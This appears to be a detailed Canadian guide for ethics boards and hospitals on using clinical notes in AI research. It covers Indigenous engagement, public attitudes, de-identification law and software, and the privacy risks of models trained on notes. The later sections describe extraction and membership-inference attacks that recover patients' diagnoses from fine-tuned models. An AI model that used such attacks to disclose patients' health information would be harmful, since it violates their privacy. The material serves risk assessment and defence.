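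Articles 9.20 to 9.22 cover the secondary use of information that can be identified as coming from an Indigenous community or people, even if it does not identify a patient.

- **Article 9.20** requires REB review. Researchers must also engage the community before they start if the data are not publicly available or legally accessible and there is no research agreement with the community. The same duty applies if there is an agreement but neither it nor the participants' original consent covers the new use. Individual consent is a separate requirement, which an REB can waive under Article 5.5A.
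- **Article 9.21** removes the duty to engage for research that relies only on public information. Researchers should still seek culturally informed advice if the information points to a particular community.
- **Article 9.22** requires REB review when researchers link anonymous datasets and the result could reasonably be expected to identify a community. The board may then decide that engagement is needed.

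Hospital notes will usually fall under Article 9.20, because they are not public and the hospital rarely has a research agreement with the patient's community. An REB has good reason to reject any argument that notes released under a privacy statute are "legally accessible", since that reading would exempt almost every lawful study of health records.

Engagement can mean a community's formal approval, a research agreement, joint planning or advice from a group that knows the community's customs. The researcher and the community decide the form together. A community may also choose only to acknowledge a project and raise no objection. Researchers can ask the REB for an exception to the engagement requirement if they have an acceptable reason.

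Researchers still need individual consent where the policy requires it, even if the community has agreed to the research. They also still have a duty to engage the community if individual consent is waived.

Some institutions have added their own review. Carleton University's *August 2026 Newsletter* (2026) describes an Indigenous Research Ethics Board developed in consultation with Indigenous communities. It also describes a policy, approved in April 2026, that covers research involving Indigenous peoples, languages, lands and knowledges.

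### OCAP and free text

OCAP, which stands for ownership, control, access and possession, is a set of First Nations principles for governing information. Under these principles, a First Nation collectively owns information about its community, controls how others collect and use it, has access to it wherever it is held, and possesses it physically or through a steward it trusts. The principles are specific to First Nations, so researchers should not assume they reflect what Inuit or Métis communities want.

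In the First Nations Regional Longitudinal Health Survey, communities choose a regional organisation to hold the data, and local authorities decide who may see them and on what conditions. The organisation assesses each request and makes a recommendation.

Hospitals hold the clinical notes, and provincial law lets the hospital or another official decide whether to release them. TCPS 2 calls for engagement, which can leave communities with much less than control. For example, a community that disputes researchers' interpretation can have its view heard or reported, but Article 9.17 gives it no right to block publication. The Panel also expects researchers to respect First Nations' priorities "with appropriate deference" to privacy legislation.

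Free text makes it harder to identify which communities to engage, because a note can name a community anywhere. A discharge summary stripped of the patient's name and address might still say that she flew home to a particular First Nation, where the nursing station will change her dressings. In a set of 50,000 summaries, nobody knows which communities appear until someone searches the text. The research team is supposed to engage those communities before it uses the notes, so the hospital would have to search them first, using lists of communities, health centres and local programs.

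Deleting every community name would not solve the problem. The Panel on Research Ethics warns that in small communities where people know one another, coding often fails to hide who someone is, even in aggregated data. Deletion would also leave a First Nation unable to find its members' notes, check how well a model performs on them or ask for them to be removed. It would be better to keep a community label separate from the text, on terms the community has agreed to, so that the community could control how the notes are used without researchers seeing its name.

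The extent of engagement should also reflect what the study will do. A team that only lists medication changes and reports one overall score has a plausible case for an exception if a few summaries mention a First Nation. If the team compares the model's errors for Indigenous and other patients, Article 9.1 expressly requires engagement, because Indigenous identity is then a variable in the analysis. A community may want that comparison, but it should help decide how the team makes it and reports the result.

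### What do Canadians think about AI and their records?

Canadians are divided, and the wording of the question matters a great deal.

| Survey | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian Digital Health Survey, 2023 | 6,904 people aged 16 and over, online | Comfort with scientists using personal health data for AI research, with informed consent | 64.7% comfortable |
| Same survey | Same people | Comfort if the data are de-identified and there is no consent | 47.4% comfortable, 52.6% uncomfortable |
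| Alberta commissioner's survey, 2024 | 2,016 adults, online | Support for using "your health information to train" AI for the Alberta health system | 33% support, about 41% oppose |
| Same survey | Same people | The same, to create commercial AI products | 19% support, about 55% oppose |
| Public Health Agency of Canada, 2023 | 4,012 people, by phone and online | General comfort with health data being shared, with no mention of AI | 27% comfortable, 31% uncomfortable, 23% "it depends" |

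The first two results come from *Listening to Patients' Voices on the Use of AI in Health Care* (Chandrasekaran, Takale and Moustakas, 2025). The survey offered four answers and no neutral one, so people without a firm view had to pick a side. The percentages may also be slightly high because the study excluded about 3,200 of the 10,130 respondents for incomplete answers to the AI questions. This left men and people with higher incomes overrepresented, and men were markedly more comfortable than women with AI research on their data, with or without consent.

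The drop from 64.7% to 47.4% understates the problem for notes, because the survey asked about de-identified information. *Exploring Differential Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Cinalioglu, Elbaz and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 2021 wave included the condition "as long as the information is deidentified". An REB can't learn from either wave how people feel about researchers reading identifiable notes without consent.

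In the OIPC's Alberta survey, 58% of respondents said that being asked for consent first would make them more comfortable with AI training, 51% said the same of an ethical review beforehand, and 47% of using de-identified or anonymous information. The OIPC also asked about research that benefits society, which 57% to 60% supported, depending on the safeguard described. Only 33% supported training AI for the health system, but that question mentioned no safeguards, which may explain part of the gap.

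The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Baseline Assessment of Canadians' Health Data Literacy* (2023) also found broad support for research, with 46% calling it very important that health scientists have access to health data and another 37% calling it somewhat important. In its focus groups, one participant was "fine with being a statistic, but not an identifiable person". Another objected to researchers already having the data, saying "I didn't give my permission". An Indigenous participant was willing to consent case by case, depending on the purpose.

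Support falls when a company stands to gain. It dropped from 33% to 19% in Alberta, and Liaison Strategies' *AI in Health Care*, a national poll from May 2026, found that 83% of respondents were concerned that private technology corporations will profit too much from the public system. In eight British focus groups described in *Public perceptions of health data sharing for artificial intelligence research*, participants generally trusted universities and distrusted companies, but would accept a company's involvement if it clearly benefited patients. They also doubted that anonymization works for people with rare conditions.

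### Do opt-outs bias the data?

People who favour consent, or at least an easy opt-out, can point out that a slim majority are uncomfortable with AI research on their data without consent. They can also argue that silence is weak evidence of agreement, since about half of Albertans do not know they may express a wish about their data.

Researchers who oppose opt-outs reply that people who opt out differ from those who stay. The Canadian evidence gives this some support. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that people with lower incomes and people aged 35 to 64 were less comfortable with AI research without consent. If they opted out, models would be trained on fewer of their notes. But people who report discomfort in a survey may not act on it, and the Alberta figures suggest that few people opt out.

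The size of the bias depends heavily on whether the hospital uses opt-in or opt-out. Suppose, as an invented example, that one group makes up 20% of patients. If 16% of that group and 6% of everyone else opt out, the group's share of the notes falls only to about 18%. If the hospital instead asks everyone to opt in, and 30% of the group and 50% of the rest agree, the share falls to 13%. Bias found in consent studies, where people must reply to be included, therefore can't be assumed to be the same under an opt-out. British researchers considering an opt-out for a project to train stroke models on 118,736 people's records consulted patients and the public about it (Heseltine-Carp, Thurtson and colleagues, 2025, *Opinions of the UK general public and stroke survivors*).

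A small overall bias can still be serious for a small group. If one First Nation declines, a model may learn nothing from its members' notes. This drawback of respecting the decision gives researchers a reason to offer terms the community would accept.

TCPS 2 requires the removal of notes from patients who have refused, so concern about bias cannot justify using them. The remaining dispute is about whether to invite more refusals by publicising the choice. Hospitals could reduce the resulting bias by giving researchers counts of the patients who opted out, by age, sex and other broad characteristics. The researchers could then give more weight to similar patients who stayed, as Chandrasekaran and colleagues did to correct for people missing from their survey analysis. Weighting cannot correct for differences the hospital never recorded, but it would let an REB see how much an opt-out had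 distorted the data.

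## Can clinical notes be made non-identifiable?

If a hospital can show that its notes no longer identify anyone, PHIPA does not require consent, a research plan or a research agreement before the hospital releases them, although the researcher still needs ethics review under TCPS 2. According to Henderson, many AI developers seek out anonymized health data because approval for research on identifiable records takes more time and money. But if the notes do still identify someone, the hospital has released personal health information without authority.

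PHIPA also regulates the act of removing identifiers. In PHIPA Decision 175 (2022), which concerned a custodian that de-identified patients' information and sold it, the Ontario commissioner's office ruled that de-identifying is itself a use of personal health information but needs no consent. According to the law firm BLG's *De-identification of personal information and the new IPC Ontario guidelines*, custodians that routinely de-identify information must say so in their public privacy statements and take reasonable steps to make re-identification sufficiently unlikely. The custodian in Decision 175 had met this last requirement because its contract barred the buyer from using any information that turned out to identify someone and the buyer had reasonable security.

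Even after information is de-identified, PHIPA forbids anyone to use it to identify a patient, with some exceptions, such as for the custodian that de-identified it. A person who wilfully breaks this rule faces a fine of up to $200,000, up to a year in prison, or both, and an organisation faces a fine of up to $1 million. Henderson finds no direct ban of this kind in Alberta's Health Information Act. That Act's rules on collecting information bind custodians, so they would probably not apply to an outsider who re-identified a patient.

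### The legal tests

| | Ontario (PHIPA) | Quebec (anonymization regulation) | Alberta (Health Information Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Nobody could foreseeably use the information to identify the patient | The process is irreversible and the remaining risk of re-identification is very low | Nobody can readily ascertain the patient's identity from the information |
| Does other information count? | Yes, if its use is reasonably foreseeable | Yes, if it is reasonably available, including in public | The test refers only to the information itself |
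| Duties afterwards | Reasonable steps against re-identification, and a ban on attempting it | Periodic reassessment and a register | No direct ban on re-identification |

Quebec's anonymization regulation, in force since 30 May 2024, applies to public bodies, private enterprises and professional orders, according to Mondaq's *New Québec regulation governing how personal information can be anonymized*. An organisation must consider the nature of the information, the purpose of anonymizing it, and the effort, resources and skill needed to re-identify people. It must also apply three criteria, which for a set of discharge summaries amount to asking whether someone could single out one patient, connect separate records about the same patient, or infer something new about a patient. Mondaq's *Quebec's Anonymization Regulation* adds that since 1 January 2025 organisations have had to keep a register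 of what they anonymize, and that they must reassess the re-identification risk as technology changes.

Ontario's statute contains no comparable procedure. Lockton (2022) explained in *What is ‘reasonable’?*, a presentation from the commissioner's office, that privacy law generally defines de-identification as a concept and leaves the technical standard open. A hospital must therefore be able to document why it thought its method was good enough.

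PHIPA's English text uses "de-identify" where its official French text uses "anonymiser", but the Ontario commissioner's latest guidelines treat de-identification and anonymization as very different things (Palisson, 2026, *Nouveau guide officiel ontarien sur l’anonymisation des renseignements personnels*). A team with members in Toronto and Montreal should agree on which legal test it means before using either word.

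### The Ontario commissioner's 2025 guidelines

The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario published updated guidelines on de-identifying structured data on 15 October 2025, replacing its 2016 version. They are not legally binding, but the law firm BLG thinks an organisation that follows them and gets below the right risk threshold will very likely satisfy the commissioner. Khaled El Emam, a University of Ottawa professor, worked on the update as the office's scholar-in-residence.

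Di Felice (2025), in *Ontario Releases Updated Deidentification Guidelines*, describes a 12-step process. Its main stages are:

1. Decide whether the data will go to the public, to an outside recipient or to someone inside the organisation.
2. Sort the columns into direct identifiers, such as names, and indirect ones, such as age and postal code.
3. Remove or replace the direct identifiers.
4. Set a risk threshold according to how seriously re-identification would invade people's privacy.
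5. Estimate the probability that someone will attack the data.
6. Calculate how easily an attacker could identify a record, and blur the indirect identifiers until the risk falls below the threshold.
7. Document the work and reassess the risk, typically every two or three years.

The calculation multiplies two probabilities:

risk of re-identification = probability of an attack × vulnerability of the data

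Vulnerability depends on how many people in the table share the same identifying details. Suppose 20 patients are women aged 45 to 49 from the same city. Someone who knows that a friend is among them has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the right row, so the vulnerability is 5%. If only one woman fits, the vulnerability is 100%, and the hospital might widen the age band until more patients match.

The threshold is 5% when re-identification would seriously invade privacy and 9% when it would do so only slightly. For a public release, the commissioner's office assumes that an attack will happen, so sensitive data need groups of at least 20 and the least sensitive data need groups of at least 11. A private release can use smaller groups, because contracts and security make an attack less likely. The hospital estimates the probability of a deliberate attack by an insider, accidental recognition of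 an acquaintance and a data breach, and uses the highest of the three. The guidelines put the probability of an insider attack at 30% when controls are moderate and the insider is moderately capable and motivated. If that is the highest figure, a group of seven gives a risk of about 4.3%, which is below the 5% threshold.

Palisson argues that these probabilities are unrealistic. Under weak controls, they give a 40% chance of an attack even by an insider with little skill or motive. Assuming that every public dataset will be attacked also treats the vaccination records of olive pickers from the 1950s as being as likely a target as the cancer records of heads of state. These objections are fair if a hospital reads the numbers as forecasts. The numbers are easier to defend as safety margins, because overestimating the risk means researchers lose some detail, while underestimating it puts patients'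 privacy at risk.

Another criticism from Palisson, which matters more for clinical notes, is that the guidelines concentrate on identity disclosure, meaning attaching a name to a record. They contain less guidance on inferring a fact about someone or working out that the person is in the dataset, although they require the risk of both to be very low. An organisation that followed only the Ontario calculation would not cover everything in Quebec's regulation.

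### Why the calculation does not suit notes

The guidelines cover only structured data and assume that each person appears in only one row. Clinical notes meet neither condition, because they are free text and a patient with a chronic illness may have dozens of them.

Nearly every note is also unique. If a hospital treated the full wording of a summary as its identifying characteristics, each summary would form a group of one, with a vulnerability of 100%. The overall risk would then equal the probability of an attack, which is 30% in the example above, six times the strictest threshold. The hospital would have to rely entirely on security and contracts to reduce it.

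That overstates the danger, because an outsider doesn't know how a doctor phrased a note. A fairer calculation would count only the facts an outsider might know, such as the patient's age, job or accident. But someone would first have to read the notes and decide which facts those are. The hospital would then have to edit the notes until several patients shared all of those facts. It could change "fell from a grain elevator" to "fell from a height" and then to "injured at work", but by then neither a doctor nor a model could use the note to predict the kind of injury.

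### How software removes identifiers from text

Hospitals can find identifiers in notes in three ways, and often combine them.

**Rules** find identifiers by matching patterns, such as the alternating letters and digits of a Canadian postal code, or known words, such as the name on the patient's hospital registration record. They work well on fixed formats but miss misspellings, nicknames and the names of relatives who aren't on that record.

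**Trained taggers** learn from notes in which people have already marked the identifiers. They use the surrounding words, so they can learn that "Dr. Parkinson" is a person and "Parkinson's disease" is a diagnosis. They may do worse on notes from a hospital with different writing habits and abbreviations.

**Language models** can follow instructions in ordinary words. Staff could ask a model to find every name and any other detail that might let a neighbour recognise the patient, a category that is hard to express as a rule. A model that rewrites the whole note may alter its clinical content, so it is safer to have the model list the identifying passages and let simpler software remove them. The hospital must run the model somewhere it may lawfully send identifiable notes.

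A Canadian review, *Ethical Considerations for Machine Learning Research Using Free-Text Electronic Medical Records* (2025), describes combinations of rules and taggers as the state of the art.

The software then masks or replaces what it finds. Masking puts a blank or a general label in place of the name. Replacement puts in an invented name, which keeps the sentence readable and makes any real name the software missed harder to spot among the false ones. A model also needs each name to be replaced the same way every time so that it can keep track of who is who, and UTOPIAN's random proxies did not do this. Staff can shift all of a patient's dates by the same number of days, so that the time between an operation and an infection stays correct.

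Finally, people check a sample of the notes by marking every identifier by hand and comparing their marks with the software's. **Recall** is the share of real identifiers that the software found, and **precision** is the share of its findings that are identifiers. If recall is low, some identifiers remain in the notes and patients could be recognized. Low precision means that the software has deleted ordinary text, such as a disease it mistook for a surname.

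### What a recall figure means

The same de-identification output can have very different recall depending on how errors are scored. *Your Most Valuable Data is Trapped in Text*, a webinar presentation by El Emam and Hou, compares several ways of scoring two small errors. In the first error, the software removes "Dr. Ana Lee" when the identifier is only "Ana Lee". In the second, it removes "Alicinia" but leaves the surname "Chen" in the note.

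| Scoring method | Recall when the software removes too much | Recall when the software leaves the surname |
|---|---|---|
| Count each character | 100% | 62% |
| Accept a match if at least half overlaps | 100% | 100% |
| Require an exact match | 0% | 0% |
| Require the whole identifier to be covered | 100% | 0% |

The second method gives a perfect score to a note that still shows the patient's surname. The third counts it as an error when the software also removes a harmless title. Requiring the software to remove the whole identifier comes closest to measuring how well it protects privacy. A research ethics board that receives a recall figure should therefore also ask which scoring method was used.

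Repeated identifiers cause a similar problem. If "Ana Liu" appears three times in a note and the software finds two of them, ordinary recall is 67%, but anyone can still read the name. El Emam and Hou therefore propose "all-or-nothing" recall, which counts an identifier as protected only if the software catches every occurrence in the document, making recall for her name zero.

The Canadian review, citing two earlier works, reports that de-identification software has a recall of 85% to 98% on clinical text, and warns that it sometimes misses subtle identifiers. It also cites Tu and colleagues, who found that software removed most direct identifiers from family doctors' notes but could leave some patient information behind. The range is not specific to any language or type of identifier, and current language models may do better. A hospital still needs to test the software on its own notes,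 because results from another institution's notes may not apply.

Removing identifiers from French notes needs particular care. "Côté" is a common surname in Quebec, but "côté" is also the ordinary word for "side" and appears in notes about, for example, pain on the left side. A tagger trained on English text could miss the surname or remove the word where it means "side". A hospital with notes in both languages should report recall for each, since a good overall figure could hide a poor result for the language with fewer notes.

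### How many identifiers would remain?

If 10,000 notes contain eight identifiers each, software with 99% recall would miss 800 of the 80,000 identifiers. If the misses are independent, the probability that a note contains at least one missed identifier is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 7.7%, so roughly 770 notes would contain one.

| Recall | Identifiers missed | Notes with at least one missed identifier |
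|---|---|---|
| 85% | 12,000 | About 7,280 |
| 98% | 1,600 | About 1,490 |
| 99% | 800 | About 770 |
| 99.9% | 80 | About 80 |

To expect fewer than one miss in the whole set, the hospital would need recall above 99.99875%.

In practice, misses are probably not independent, because software that fails to recognise an unusual surname is likely to miss it every time it appears. The 800 misses could therefore fall in as few as 100 notes or as many as 800. If they cluster around names that were rare in the software's training data, patients with those names will bear most of the risk, and average recall will not show this.

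Some missed identifiers are more serious than others. A health card number left in a note identifies one person, while a ward telephone number reveals little about the patient. El Emam and Hou separate direct identifiers from indirect ones, and cautiously assume that any missed identifier makes re-identification possible. A hospital could apply this distinction by setting a much higher recall target for names and health card numbers than for cities and dates.

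The size of the checked sample also limits what the hospital can claim. If reviewers read 200 notes and find no remaining identifiers, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1.5% of all the notes still contain any. In a set of 10,000, nearly 150 notes could still contain identifiers.

### Identifying a patient without a name

Suppose a summary says that the patient was driving the snowplough that went through the ice on the first day of a town's winter carnival. The sentence has no name, number or exact date, so software with perfect recall could leave it untouched, because recall measures only the kinds of identifier that people marked in the sample. Anyone who follows the local news could identify the patient, so the summary is still personal health information under PHIPA.

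A researcher could accidentally recognise a friend in a note that tells a story. The snowplough driver's friend, for example, would recognise the accident at once and then learn whatever else the summary contains. Palisson doubts that this could happen with a well-prepared table, because 15 or 20 people would share the friend's characteristics. That is a good argument about tables, but it does not apply to a note like the driver's.

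Reviewers could rewrite the sentence to say that the patient's vehicle went through ice, which keeps the medically useful fact of cold-water immersion, but they would have to notice the sentence first. Reading all 10,000 notes at three minutes each would take 500 hours. A language model could flag notes for review, but the hospital would need to test how often the model missed stories like this one, and reviewers may disagree about which stories are recognisable.

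Small details from several notes can also identify a patient when combined. One summary mentions that the patient teaches music, another that she has twins, and a third that she moved from Iceland. El Emam and Hou's all-or-nothing measure works within a single document, so it would not detect this combination. Researchers who follow patients over time need linked notes, so this risk is hardest to avoid in some of the most useful studies.

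The risk also grows after release, and a hospital cannot improve the de-identification of a file that others have already copied. Henderson cites research in which deep learning matched chest X-rays of the same patient with up to 95.5% accuracy, even when the images were up to ten years apart. If one X-ray has a name attached, a match could link a de-identified image, and any notes filed with it, to that person.

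### Can security make up for imperfect de-identification?

Under federal law, information is identifiable if there is a "serious possibility" that someone could identify a person from it, alone or with other available information. Mondaq's *Anonymization pitfalls* describes how the federal privacy commissioner applied this test to mobility data that the Public Health Agency of Canada used during the COVID-19 pandemic. The data counted as non-identifiable because of a combination of measures, including scrambled device identifiers, minimum group sizes, contracts that banned re-identification, and supervised access.

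Hospitals can use similar controls for notes, such as keeping the text on their own server, recording who opens it, blocking copying and forbidding attempts to identify patients. PHIPA's wording supports taking these measures into account, because its test concerns what is foreseeable "in the circumstances". If a note contains only a weak indirect clue to the patient's identity, the controls could reasonably be enough to make it non-identifiable.

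Controls help much less with the names that software misses. They make deliberate attempts to re-identify patients less likely, but a researcher who reads "Mrs. Chen" in a note has identified the patient without trying to. A careful Ontario hospital would therefore still treat the 10,000 notes above as personal health information after running the software. It would release them under section 44 and present the de-identification to the REB as a safeguard. If it published the notes, it would also lose the benefit of the controls.

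### Should the law cover de-identified notes?

Henderson accepts that AI developers need large amounts of detailed health data and does not want to restrict access to anonymized data. The argument is that privacy law should stop treating such data as harmless. By leaving anonymized data largely unregulated, the law encourages organisations to produce and share them, even though improving technology makes the line between anonymized and identifiable data unstable. Henderson recommends that:

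- governments set standards for anonymization by regulation, so that they can update them;
- every province ban re-identification, with heavy penalties;
- organisations assess the privacy risks and sign a data-sharing agreement before they release data that still carry a risk of indirect identification;
- organisations notify the privacy commissioner, or even seek approval, when such data are highly sensitive;
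- lighter rules apply to anonymized data, such as a very high standard for public release and a record of who receives sensitive files.

Alberta has already adopted part of this approach in its new public-sector privacy law, which is separate from the Health Information Act. BLG reports that when a public body gives non-personal data to an outside organisation, it must have the recipient agree to meet security conditions, not re-identify the data, limit further use, and destroy the data when the work is done.

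Another reason for oversight, according to Patricia Kosseim, Ontario's privacy commissioner, is that even properly de-identified health data can support conclusions about a group, and its members may then be stigmatized or denied insurance.

Others worry that strict standards can make data useless. A federal bill that died in January 2025 would have defined anonymization as permanent and irreversible, so that nobody could be identified "by any means". Henderson argues that organisations could rarely if ever meet this standard, and that data which did meet it would contain too little detail for health AI. Developers might then turn to foreign data that represent Canadian patients poorly. In *Ontario's IPC updates internationally renowned de-identification guidelines*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, El Emam similarly says there is no point in paying to de-identify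 data that end up with little use, and that "if you strangle access" AI innovation becomes very difficult.

A strict standard for non-identifiability quickly makes notes less useful for research. Listing medication changes requires knowing which drug came first, so deleting every date would ruin that task, although shifting the dates would not. Deleting occupations would remove the mining job that explains a patient's lung disease. Removing every unusual event would leave mostly routine admissions, and a model tested on those would look safer than it is.

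Palisson suggests asking the recipients which details matter most to them. The specialist would then preserve as much of that detail as the risk threshold allowed, and the recipients would try a de-identified sample before accepting the rest. For the medication model, this could mean keeping drug names, doses and the intervals between dates, while removing family details and places that the model never uses. The hospital would still have to check the remaining text for stories like the snowplough driver's.

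## Does training a model on notes carry different risks from testing one?

Training carries a risk that testing does not, because it changes the model, and the changed model may later reproduce passages from the notes. The university team in the earlier example plans to train on 45,000 discharge summaries and test on 5,000. The test produces lists of medication changes and perhaps software logs, which are personal health information if someone could tie them to a patient. The team can delete these files, and testing does not change the model unless a company running it has kept the notes for its own training.

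Training on the other 45,000 summaries differs from testing because it changes the model's parameters. The model predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) in a summary from the ones before it, and training adjusts the parameters to make the correct token more likely. Over thousands of summaries, the model picks up the patterns of medical writing. The same process can make one patient's passage so likely that the model reproduces it word for word, which researchers call **memorisation**. Any memorised passages stay in the model even if the team deletes the summaries after three years, as it has promised.

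### How someone could get information out

In an **extraction** attack, someone prompts the model, perhaps with a patient's name and birth date, and looks for real details in its output. In **membership inference**, the attacker already has a note and tries to find out whether it was in the training set. Attackers usually measure how well the model predicts the note's wording, since models tend to predict their training text better than new text. Membership itself can be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on notes from its HIV clinic, anyone who confirmed that a patient's note was in the training set would learn the diagnosis.

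### What experiments on health records found

In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) further trained an 8-billion-parameter version of the open model Llama 3 on 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System to suggest diagnoses. On 2,000 records held back for testing, its first suggestion was right 54.8% of the time, up from 48.6% before this training.

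The researchers then gave the model the openings of its training records and checked whether it continued with at least 30 consecutive tokens from the original. It did so in 2.3% of cases with a 50-token opening and 28.2% with a 500-token opening. Before the adjustment, the figures were 0% and 7.2%, so some of the matches with the longer opening were text that any model might predict.

Across 10,000 outputs, the adjusted model reproduced 3,192 identifiers that the researchers confirmed against the records: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. The names can include those of doctors who signed reports, so the total is not a count of patients exposed. The attack also requires someone to already have the start of the record, which few outsiders would.

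In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) tested what people who know much less could learn from a trained model. They further trained Qwen3.5, an open 9-billion-parameter model, on 378,035 identifiable notes about 26,948 patients of small American family practices. They then asked it to write notes about particular patients, giving it different amounts of background, and checked whether the notes revealed any of six sensitive diagnoses.

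A model might predict a diagnosis from a patient's age and sex without memorising anything. To separate this from memorisation, the researchers selected 400 patients for each diagnosis, 200 from the training set and 200 from outside it. Half of each group had the diagnosis, and the groups were similar in age, sex and number of notes. In the table, a score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1.0 is perfect.

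| What the attacker knows | Average score for patients in the training set | Advantage over similar patients outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, marital status, occupation and number of children | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| The same, plus the patient's name | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| The same, plus some medications | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Name, birth date, date of last visit, doctor's name and clinic location | 0.74 | 0.22 |

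The last row is the worrying one because a billing clerk or a relative who sees an appointment reminder could have all of this information. With those details, the score was 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV. Almost 96% of the notes the model wrote from them contained at least one passage copied from the patient's real notes. Those generated notes drew on nearly three different visits on average.

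When the model disclosed an abortion, bipolar disorder or HIV in response to these details, it was right at least 98% of the time. That figure would probably be lower in ordinary use, because about half the patients in the test had the diagnosis in question, while only about 1% of the patients in the training set had HIV. If the model wrongly attributed HIV to 1% of patients without it, then among 10,000 patients, 100 of them with HIV, it would produce 99 false disclosures and at most 100 true ones. False disclosures can also harm patients, but they would give an attacker less reason to trust any disclosure.

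Ronaghi and colleagues found that 36% of the copied tokens were standard phrases that reveal little about a patient, such as lists of symptoms the patient did not have. Clinicians often paste text from one note into the next, and 37.5% of the revealing passages unique to one patient appeared in several of that patient's notes. Removing repeated passages before training should therefore reduce memorisation without losing much clinical content.

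The experiment was close to a worst case. The researchers trained the model only on notes from patients with at least one of the six diagnoses, and they left the names in. They also skipped the later training that turns a model into a chat assistant, which might suppress copying or make the model more responsive to requests for private details. The experiment shows that serious leakage can happen, but a hospital would have to test its own model to learn how much it leaks.

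Earlier results were more reassuring. Ronaghi and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which Lehman and colleagues tried to recover patients' names and conditions from BERT, an older kind of language model, and largely failed. But BERT fills in missing words, whereas current models write whole notes, so the result is weak evidence about the risks of current models.

*Membership Inference Attack Susceptibility of Clinical Language Models* (Jagannatha, Rawat and Yu, 2021) tested membership inference on BERT and GPT-2, an early text-writing model. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (Nemecek and Yun, 2025), a preliminary study of a newer system that answers questions about health records, found limited but measurable leakage. On this evidence, extraction from a model trained on identifiable notes is a more pressing danger than membership inference.

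### Is the trained model itself personal health information?

No Canadian privacy commissioner appears to have ruled on this question for a model trained on clinical notes. A model's file contains only numbers, and nobody can read a patient's history by looking at them.

The fact that people can't read a model directly does not settle whether it contains patient information, because an encrypted chart is also unreadable until software processes it, and it is still a health record. The comparison is imperfect, because decryption returns the whole chart exactly, while a model returns fragments mixed with invented text. The question that best fits PHIPA's definition of identifying information is whether someone could foreseeably obtain real information about a patient from the particular model. With a model like the one in the family-practice experiment, someone probably could. A model that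 can output only a billing code gives an attacker much less information.

Canada's federal, provincial and territorial privacy commissioners imply that an AI model can contain personal information. Their joint *Principles for responsible, trustworthy and privacy-protective generative AI technologies* (2023) call for ways to access or correct personal information "contained in an AI model". They also ask developers to test whether outsiders could extract training data when that would affect people's privacy. The principles do not bind the commissioners in any investigation.

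The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), conducted with the Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta regulators, found that OpenAI had broken private-sector privacy laws in developing the models behind ChatGPT. The commissioners did not need to decide whether the models' parameters were personal information, because their reasoning mainly concerned the data that OpenAI collected and the personal information that ChatGPT disclosed in its answers.

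The European Data Protection Board has issued an opinion that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, because its parameters may retain some of those data. The opinion has no force in Canada, but Thompson and Giroux (2025), in *Use of personal data in training and deployment of AI*, suggest that Canadian companies look to it. A careful hospital could reasonably start from the same assumption.

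When a model produces a passage about a real patient, that passage is personal health information, even if the law does not treat the model's parameters as such. A hospital could therefore disclose a patient's information by letting an unauthorized person prompt the model.

### Publishing the model or giving it to another hospital

If the model contains personal health information, publishing it would breach PHIPA's limits on what researchers may publish. Publication is also irreversible, because anyone could copy the file, prompt it as often as they liked and try attacks invented after its release. To avoid relying on unsettled law, the hospital can use its research agreement to forbid publication without its written permission, and make that permission depend on the results of extraction tests.

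Giving the model to a second hospital raises the same question on a smaller scale. If the model counts as personal health information, the university team would need the same authority to share it as to share the summaries themselves. Otherwise, an ordinary contract would be enough.

The second hospital would probably train the model further on its own notes, but it should not expect this to erase the first hospital's notes from the model. Li and colleagues compared the passages that a medical model could reproduce before and after a second round of training. Of the passages that either version reproduced, 50% to 87% were reproduced by both. They measured this on published guidelines and abstracts, so the range for clinical notes could differ.

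### Can a patient withdraw after training?

Deleting a patient's notes from the hospital's files does not remove their effect from a model already trained on them. OpenAI told the commissioners that the effect of each piece of training data is spread across billions of parameters, and that it could not reverse that effect. Instead, it blocked verified personal information from appearing in ChatGPT's answers and filtered it out of later training.

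The commissioners found that OpenAI had not given people an adequate way to withdraw consent and have their information deleted. They recommended that OpenAI "untrain" its models on information it had collected without consent, or show why it could not. After OpenAI added a tool that masks identifying details before training, the federal commissioner accepted its combined measures as adequate. The British Columbia and Alberta commissioners still considered the lack of consent unresolved.

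Those findings do not apply directly to hospitals. An REB can lawfully waive consent for research on notes, so a patient's later objection would not make the original training unlawful. The recommendation is more relevant where researchers had no authority to collect the notes. If someone had trained a model on the records that UTOPIAN collected after its approval lapsed in 2022, destroying those records would not have been enough.

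If a patient withdraws after a hospital has adjusted a model using their notes, the most reliable remedy is to go back to the original model and repeat the adjustment without those notes. This costs far less than building a model from nothing, but the hospital must still have the other patients' notes. A research agreement that requires the team to destroy all 45,000 summaries after three years would make the remedy impossible from then on. The research plan should therefore state the date after which a withdrawal can no longer change the model, and any notice to patients should give the same date.

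Blocking is a weaker substitute because a filter that looks for a patient's name may miss a story about the patient that leaves the name out. The filter also works only while the hospital controls the model, since anyone with a copy of the parameters can run the model without it.

### What do the protections cost?

**De-identifying the notes first** should make targeted extraction harder, because an attacker who types in a patient's name, birth date or visit dates would have less to match in the training data. But Li and colleagues read 200 outputs that overlapped with the training records and found 30 identifiers that their detection tool had missed, plus 98 other sensitive details, such as alcohol use and family circumstances. They did not measure how much accuracy the model would lose if trained on de-identified records.

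**Differential privacy** is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the trained model. In the usual method, the software caps the influence of each training example and adds random noise to every adjustment. Take two sets of notes, D and D′, that are identical except for one note. For any group S of possible trained models, the method M guarantees that:

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

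Epsilon (ε) is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget gives stronger protection. Delta (δ) is a very small allowance for failure. If ε is 1, including the note can multiply the probability of any result by at most about 2.7, apart from that allowance. If ε is 4, the limit is about 55, and at 6 it is about 400, which is a weak formal guarantee even when known attacks fail.

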